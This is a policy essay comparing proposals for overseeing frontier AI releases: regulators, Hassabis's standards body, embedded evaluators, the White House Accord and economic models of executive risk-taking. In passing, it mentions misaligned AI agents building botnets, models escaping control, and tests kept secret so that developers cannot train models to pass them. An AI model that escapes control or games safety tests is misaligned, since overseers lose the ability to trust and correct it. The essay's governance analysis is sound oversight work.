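These arguments don't apply directly to a company's decisions about its own product. Dahl and Estlund were writing about government, and a chief executive who approves a model doesn't command anyone outside the company. Carmakers also expose strangers to risk, and few people call them guardians. But legislators limit the risks from cars through safety standards and negligence law. The authority objection is strongest against an executive who would set such limits for AI, whether in an industry body or in public office without a public mandate. Inside the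 executive's own company, the objection mainly implies that someone else should decide how much risk is acceptable, and it gives no reason to stop an executive from being more cautious than the law requires.

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, takes roughly this position in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. She welcomes Amodei's call for a slowdown but argues that companies alone should not decide how much risk societies accept.

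### The comparison with central bankers

The best reply to Dahl and Estlund is that democracies already let unelected experts make decisions that affect everyone. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises interest rates, some people lose their jobs, and no voter can reverse the decision. A country that trusts economists to manage its money might also trust AI executives to oversee the systems their companies build.

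But the economists hold their power on conditions that Congress set:

| | Governors of the Federal Reserve | Chief executives of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them | The company's board chooses them, or they founded the company |
| Mandate | Congress requires them to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | The company sets its own mission, within the law |
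| Removal | The law lets the president remove them for cause, and Congress can change their powers | The board can usually dismiss them, but voters and their representatives cannot |

The law also bars the governors from owning bank shares. In Dahl's terms, this arrangement is delegation, because the public's representatives chose the goal and can take the power back. AI executives meet none of these three conditions. The closest thing to a public mandate is the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI.

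An executive could meet the conditions by moving into public office. If a president nominated an AI executive to run a regulator, the Senate confirmed the choice and a law defined the agency's duties, the authority objection would largely disappear. That objection concerns how a person gets the power, so it doesn't exclude anyone for having run a company. The financial objection would remain unless the executive sold their shares.

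Delegation also works better for inflation than it would for AI. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to independent officials only when they can state a clear goal, and should keep major choices about a society's values for themselves. The British government gives the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation, but nobody has set a comparable figure for AI. California's law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but doesn't set the probability at which a company has to stop. A legislature that created an AI regulator without setting such a limit would leave the moral question of how much risk is acceptable to a different set of experts.

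### A regulator with the power to block a release

Most critics who want more regulation would give the final decision to a public body. Ramos wants an independent institution with the staff and money to monitor the market. In an executive order, Trump asked companies to let the government examine a new model first, for as long as 30 days, before any other trusted partner receives it. Ramos argues that assessing a model that quickly would take far more public expertise than now exists.

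Amodei wants a public regulator too. Sacks said in August that Amodei had moved from wanting an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines) to wanting an "FAA for AI" (the Federal Aviation Administration). The comparison fits Amodei's call for regulators who can block a model, because the FAA has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Amodei has also cited commercial aviation as an industry that built a safety culture despite competition.

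Sacks objects that the FAA and FDA take years to approve new products, while AI companies may replace a model within months. Legislators could set a deadline for each review, but a short deadline would help only if the agency had enough staff to meet it. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks, so an AI agency modeled on it would not keep companies entirely out of the process.

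Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter system in September 2026. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said, as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Before Anthropic's pause in November, Sanders's office also complained that AI companies had promised to pause if the technology outpaced their safeguards but had taken no meaningful steps to do so.

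The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies that build advanced models would need a federal charter, would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, and could not release a model without approval. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

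The House bill would bar companies from training or modifying the models it covers, or releasing any they had held back, until the department had a full staff and had written its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill's general threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, which the department's head would adjust every year. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

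Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a board of AI specialists that would give the agency independent advice. This follows Estlund's distinction, since the specialists would contribute knowledge and a public official would decide. Some people who build these systems have endorsed the plan, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

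The bill would address the objection about authority more fully than the one about incumbents. Elected representatives would create the department and could abolish it, but charters would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and a long pause would keep today's leading companies ahead. The department's secretary would also answer to the president. Trump has rejected guardrails on AI, so a secretary he chose might approve models freely. A government could also abuse the department's powers for its own ends.

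Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the party to make a pause and a ban its first priority. But those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models.

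The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, is less restrictive than the Sanders and Casar bill, which would make companies wait for officials to approve a release. It would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Companies could generally proceed unless officials stepped in, so the government would have to notice the danger in time. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November, adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

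## Proposals to share oversight between companies, outside experts and government

Several plans from 2026 would leave AI executives with part of the oversight and give the rest to outside experts or officials. They differ on who pays, who appoints the overseers, who sees the model, who can stop a release, and what happens to a company that refuses. Elon Musk's plan for rivals to test each other's models relies almost entirely on the companies. The plans below also involve outsiders, but most leave the final decision with executives, at least at first.

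### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He still belonged to DeepMind in late September, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process that would work roughly like this:

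1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary to begin with.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
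4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power. Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Executives would have a voice but could not outvote everyone else. Hassabis did not specify who would choose the independent members, who would be a weaker check if the companies picked them.

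During the voluntary stage, only the developer could stop a release. A company that refused to share its model would lose little except the prestige Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry. Once the tests became mandatory, a company that refused them would lose the American market for that model. Shutting a company out of the market would take a law or some other government order, since the companies can't do that to one another. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

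The plan partly addresses Aidan Gomez's complaint that safety rules protect large companies, because models below the thresholds would be exempt. But like Musk's plan, it would miss problems that arise during internal use. It would also do little about a model that a foreign company had published online, since a US ban wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous abilities could be in open-source models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months.

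The AI companies would also help develop the early tests, so executives' own staff would help write the tests for their companies' models. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own tests later and keep them secret from the companies, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. He called the government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the models overnight, and Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with officials who had no set procedure. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

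### How the model for it works

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The firms fund FINRA through fees, and its board has more public members than industry members. By law, almost every firm must join FINRA to trade securities for the public.

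The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals from firms and can remove its officers. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body might face the same limit if it tried to block a model on its own authority, so it would need government officials who could confirm its decisions quickly.

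FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), made corporate bond trading more transparent even though many of its members profited from secrecy. Before 2002, investors usually couldn't see what other people had paid for a bond. In July 2002, the NASD started requiring dealers to report their trades, and it published the prices of many bonds. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (2006), by Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman, found that trading costs fell by about half for the bonds the system covered. The SEC had pressed the NASD to build the system, however, so the government deserves some of the credit.

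The NASD had done much worse in the 1990s. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported on 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD ran. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but the professors found that dealers in 70 of the shares almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

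The independent board majority that Hassabis proposes resembles that remedy. But in both cases the SEC forced the industry body to act, which suggests that the government supervisor matters at least as much as the board. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee the AI body too. Congress has authorised the SEC to supervise self-regulatory organisations, but the agency's staff specialise in financial markets.

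An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. If five companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could seriously damage the body by threatening to withdraw. The law would have to require them to pay, as it does for brokers.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei would start inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026, he proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists:

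1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei, who does not want to stop training altogether, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He also warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case for evaluators doesn't depend on his estimates being exact.

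The evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. They would also report incidents and assess how the company trains its models, so they could find problems that pre-release tests would miss. They would have no power to stop anything. Amodei would leave that to the federal agency he has called for.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Amodei's proposed agency, which could block models from its first day, with Hassabis's proposal to begin with voluntary testing. A voluntary period would give researchers time to find out whether the tests work before a failed test could block a company's product. But the least careful company could decline to take part during that period, and Amodei and Hassabis both think the danger is close.

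Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework describes the agency in more detail. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", or looking for the most lenient one.

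Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, which leaked and drew criticism from people who want strong regulation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying Mythos. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's record, but a regulator's power would still depend on the bill's wording.

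### Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman promised on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give them less than that:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
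- METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks on site and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.
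- Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That was the main job Amodei had in mind. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

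OpenAI has a good deal of control over what the evaluators learn. In many cases it approves each member of the research teams, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

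Some of the terms protect the evaluators. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so publicly. It can also explain how missing information limits its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This makes it hard for OpenAI to hide that it has withheld something. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such periods usually make overseers wait before taking a job at the company they oversaw, so they could reduce Dave Karpf's worry that evaluators will go easy on a company they hope to join.

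Employees may still hesitate to talk. A few weeks before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed that. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence against self-policing. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive has a reason to keep quiet.

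Less is public about Anthropic's arrangements. A hostile opinion column, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, claims Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the figure is right, Anthropic would provide well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the managers running it might be reluctant to upset a client worth $200 million a year.

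METR reportedly takes no money from AI companies, but critics object to its personal connections. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to work with Amodei and was an early member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) relays the claim that METR is therefore less likely to challenge Anthropic, which METR denies. The field is small, so many qualified evaluators will know people at the companies. Close ties may justify having METR sit out some assessments or having a second organisation check its work, but they don't show that its findings are wrong.

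### When competitors agree to slow down

Amodei wants a waiver from competition law mainly because the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A court could see a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to limit output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

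Companies might not be able to defend such a deal on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that the engineers should take it to Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research and technical standards, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. A shared safety test would probably be easier to defend than a limit on how fast each company trains new models.

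Government supervision could exempt agreements between AI companies from competition law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the fixed commissions that stockbrokers charged, because the SEC had the power to approve or change them. A standards body under a federal agency might be able to coordinate a slowdown on the same basis, but Congress would first have to give the agency similar power over AI.

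The case also illustrates the danger Gomez has in mind, since fixed commissions kept prices high for investors until the SEC abolished them in 1975. An agency supervising an AI slowdown would have to check that each limit made people safer and did not merely protect the companies that asked for it.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

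1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors and oversees the company's response.

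The accord covers training as well as release, so it is broader than Hassabis's tests. But the company pays for all four layers, and its executives still decide on releases. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits after very different tests.

The accord has no penalty for breaking its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim under other laws that it had deceived customers or investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump may not object to that description, since he has praised AI executives for their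 "tremendous self-policing".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competition law still applies to those meetings despite the president's signature, so the companies would need to be careful about discussing the pace of development.

Critics mainly object that each company chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as the rating firms in Gomez's example. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators need somebody to support their work.

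*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports this objection. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

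The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the auditor. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's alignment. Still, AI companies could copy most of this arrangement by paying into a common fund and having an outside body assign the evaluators, much as Anthropic proposed in June. The accord doesn't require these steps or prevent companies from taking them voluntarily.

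### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, five days after the accord and about a month after he first promised an AI task force. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it rather than an AI executive. Clayton is a lawyer who spent more than two decades at Sullivan & Cromwell and later worked as a federal prosecutor in New York, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He also supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a government agency oversees an industry's own regulator.

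The force has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Emil Michael runs research and engineering at the Department of War and was a senior executive at Uber. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office and was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Members include Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

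Clayton has no ties to AI companies, which removes one possible conflict of interest, but his task force has little power over them. Under its charter, the task force reviews the risks of AI and the ways companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It can then recommend ways for agencies to improve the federal response with their existing powers. Officials told the Journal that the task force would treat industry as mainly responsible for managing AI risk.

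Trump also told the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argues that being first would help the country deal with the other dangers. But a task force that promotes an industry while reviewing its risks has competing goals, even if nobody on it owns shares in an AI company.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The White House can extend the force's work or transfer it to a government agency. A transfer could eventually produce a regulator, but Congress would have to give the agency new powers before it could run a mandatory approval system like the one Hassabis describes.

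### The designs compared

| | Hassabis's standards body | Embedded evaluators | White House Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the AI companies | Unsettled; METR reportedly takes no money from AI companies | Each company | The government |
| Who appoints the overseers | Not specified; the board would have an independent majority | The company, although Anthropic has proposed an assignment system | Each company chooses its auditor and board committee | The president |
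| Who sees the model | The body's testers, up to 30 days before release | The evaluators, during training and internal use, within limits the company sets | Company staff and the outside auditor | The reported charter covers incident reports, not model tests |
| Who can stop a release | The developer at first; later the body, if its tests become mandatory | The company's executives; Amodei would add a federal agency | The company | The company; the force has no reported power to block a model |
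| What happens to a company that refuses | Nothing at first; later it could not deploy the model in the United States | Nothing, unless a law requires evaluators | No legal penalty | No reported penalty |

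## Whether having something to lose makes an overseer careful

The White House Accord and the embedded evaluator programmes both leave release decisions to executives. Having a lot to lose, which defenders cite as one reason to let them decide, doesn't guarantee that executives will be careful. Their caution also depends on what they gain by taking the risk and how much of the harm falls on other people.

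### Sharing the harm

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) that anyone whose actions could harm others should have to suffer some damage too. They admire a rule in the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian set of laws about 3,800 years old, that ordered the death of a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They don't want to revive that penalty, and they think a fine would do if it were large enough to deter.

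The builder knows more about the foundations than the client or an inspector does, and can easily hide a shortcut there. A severe penalty gives the builder a reason to avoid even shortcuts that nobody else could find. AI executives also know things about their systems that outsiders don't, so the same reasoning seems to favour an overseer who has something to lose.

The argument matters most for rare disasters, because a good record is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Suppose a manager gets the same bonus every year until the first disaster. The manager can expect nine bonuses if the chance of disaster is 10% a year, and 99 if it is 1%. The size of the disaster doesn't affect either number, so the manager benefits from replacing frequent small losses with a rare, enormous one, and looks skilful until it happens.

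Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to harm removes bad risk-takers over time. Reckless drivers, for example, eventually crash and stop endangering others. This works less well for frontier models, because one accident could do enormous damage before anyone learned which executive was reckless.

Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They note that some overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risks as a result. When a whole system is at risk, they think certain people should never make some decisions, but they don't say which people. They are also scathing about officials who never suffer for their mistakes, so their argument is an objection to regulators with nothing to lose as well as to executives with too little to lose.

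Owning shares gives an executive only a limited reason to be careful. A shareholder profits when a risk pays off, but can't lose more than the shares are worth, however many people an accident hurts.

### A founder with $20 billion at stake

Suppose a founder's stake in an AI company is worth $20 billion. Releasing a new model early would add $5 billion to it if all went well. An accident would wipe out the stake and do $1 trillion of harm to other people. If *p* is the probability of an accident, the founder can expect to profit from the release when:

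5 × (1 − *p*) > 20 × *p*

The founder profits on average from the release when the risk *p* is below 5/25, or 20%. But the loss to everyone, including the founder's $20 billion, is $1,020 billion, so for people as a whole the release is worthwhile only when *p* is below 5/1,025, or about 0.5%. When the risk is between 0.5% and 20%, the founder profits on average while people as a whole lose.

A bigger stake doesn't make the founder more careful. If the founder owned twice as many shares, the release would add $10 billion and an accident would cost $40 billion. The founder would still expect to gain from the release as long as the chance of an accident was below 10/50, or 20%, the same limit as before.

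This calculation assumes that the founder cares only about the average outcome, but most people give large losses extra weight. Suppose the founder has another $5 billion outside the company and values each doubling of wealth equally. The founder would then accept a risk of up to about 10%. Doubling the founder's shares lowers that limit to about 8%. A larger stake therefore makes this founder slightly more careful, but the limit is still far above 0.5%.

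The example also leaves out the release's benefits to customers and other shareholders. Those benefits would have to reach $250 billion before a 20% risk became acceptable for everyone. A company also releases many models, and if each of 20 releases carried a 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one accident would be almost 10%.

### Why the founder ignores most of the harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains the gap between the founder's limit and everyone else's. He studied people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. They are "judgment proof" because a court can't collect money they don't have. Someone with $30,000 who faces a possible bill of $100,000 will act as though the bill were $30,000.

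Shavell found that this affects two decisions. The first is whether to do something dangerous at all. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The second is how much to spend on safety. Suppose the founder could cut the accident risk from 10% to 7% by spending $1 billion on precautions. Those precautions would be worth about $31 billion to everyone combined but only $750 million to the founder, who would lose money by paying for them.

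The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. If the same precautions met the court's standard, they would protect the founder's whole stake from a lawsuit and be worth more than $2 billion to the founder. But a court would have to decide what proper care means for a frontier model. The rule would also do little to encourage care at a company whose customers would leave after an accident, ruining it even if it weren't liable.

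Shavell's result has exceptions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* acknowledges that people who can't pay for an accident sometimes overspend on preventing it, but argues that they never overspend on precautions that only make an accident less severe. An AI company might therefore still neglect measures to limit the damage after a model escapes its control.

### When the founder would die too

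Some accidents would kill the founder along with everyone else, and money is a poor measure of that loss. Someone with $20 billion would probably turn down another $5 billion if it came with a 1% chance of death. A founder's fear of death could therefore close most of the gap between 20% and 0.5% for a disaster that nobody could survive.

Fear of dying wouldn't make a founder careful enough about an accident the founder expected to survive. A cyberattack on power grids could do $1 trillion of damage without injuring anyone who runs an AI company. The founder also has to take the danger seriously for that fear to have any effect. TIME reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

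A founder who does take the risk seriously might still expect benefits large enough to justify it. Suppose the founder has 40 years left to live and believes that advanced AI would cure enough diseases to add another 40. Building the system then gives the founder more expected years of life than never building it, as long as the chance of death is below 50%. The cures might reach everybody, so the founder wouldn't necessarily be acting selfishly. But other people, who wouldn't have been asked, might not want to take that chance.

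Even this founder should usually be willing to wait. If a two-year delay cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would add about eight years to the founder's life expectancy. The case for waiting weakens if a rival would use those two years to build the system first.

A founder who believes that either their company or a rival will certainly build a dangerous AI system can have a selfish reason to continue. Suppose the founder thinks the system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if their own company built it, and a 15% chance if the rival did. Dropping out would then make the founder more likely to die. The reasoning is valid if the estimates are right. But the rival can reason the same way about its own company, and they can't both be the safer developer. People who want to build something also have a motive to believe that they would build it more safely than anyone else.

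Some executives have continued to develop AI despite fearing that it could cause a catastrophe. In February 2025 Musk, who was running xAI, put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. The following month Amodei said that building too fast could mean losing control of AI, but that "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win". TIME reported both remarks. They suggest that fear of a catastrophe isn't enough to make an executive stop, though they don't prove that either man was wrong to continue.

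### A race between companies

A mathematical model by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explores how rivalry affects safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a level of ability, which the model draws at random between zero and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
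3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. If *e*, which stands for enmity, is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

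Each team weighs two effects when it considers cutting safety a little. It becomes more likely to beat a rival, but its system also becomes more dangerous if it would have won anyway. The teams reach an equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing its own level of safety. If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each one chooses:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and *s* can't go above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance falls to zero.

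In the model, a disaster is as bad for every team as the death of its members, yet teams still cut safety because they also care about winning. A founder who cared only about survival would be just as happy if a rival won, so would have an enmity of zero and take every precaution. The argument that founders will be careful because they would die too is therefore strongest for those who care little about winning, who are probably rare among the heads of AI companies.

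More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own ability, or if both learn each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. Musk's plan for companies to test each other's models could give them that knowledge, although regular contact might reduce the hostility between them.

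The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, know exactly how dangerous that choice is, and face no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could escape the equilibrium by agreeing to be safer.

Some evidence suggests that real companies behave like the teams in the model. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TIME that several AI teams had skipped steps to launch before a competitor. But the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that companies don't always give in to that pressure.

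### Bank chiefs in the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis provides a partial test of whether large shareholdings make executives careful. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) recorded the stock and options that the chief executives of 95 American banks held at the end of 2006, then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They measured each executive's stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%.

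The median executive's stock and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay. The banks whose chiefs had the biggest stakes did worse, though they should have done better if having a lot to lose made executives careful. A stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between executives in the study, went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. The result held when the researchers controlled for bank size and earlier performance, and when they left out investment banks.

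James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, whose firms both collapsed in 2008, had the two largest holdings in the study, worth about $1.06 billion and $912 million.

The executives don't seem to have seen the crisis coming. More than three-quarters reported no sales of their own shares during the period, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged against a fall. The executives' losses on shares averaged $31.5 million, although the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks that they expected to benefit shareholders. If that is right, their stakes failed to protect the banks because they didn't recognise the danger.

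The study doesn't prove that the larger stakes caused the losses. The percentage of the bank that an executive owned had no significant relationship with share returns. The study also measured returns to shareholders, and owning shares should give an executive more reason to protect shareholders than to protect the public.

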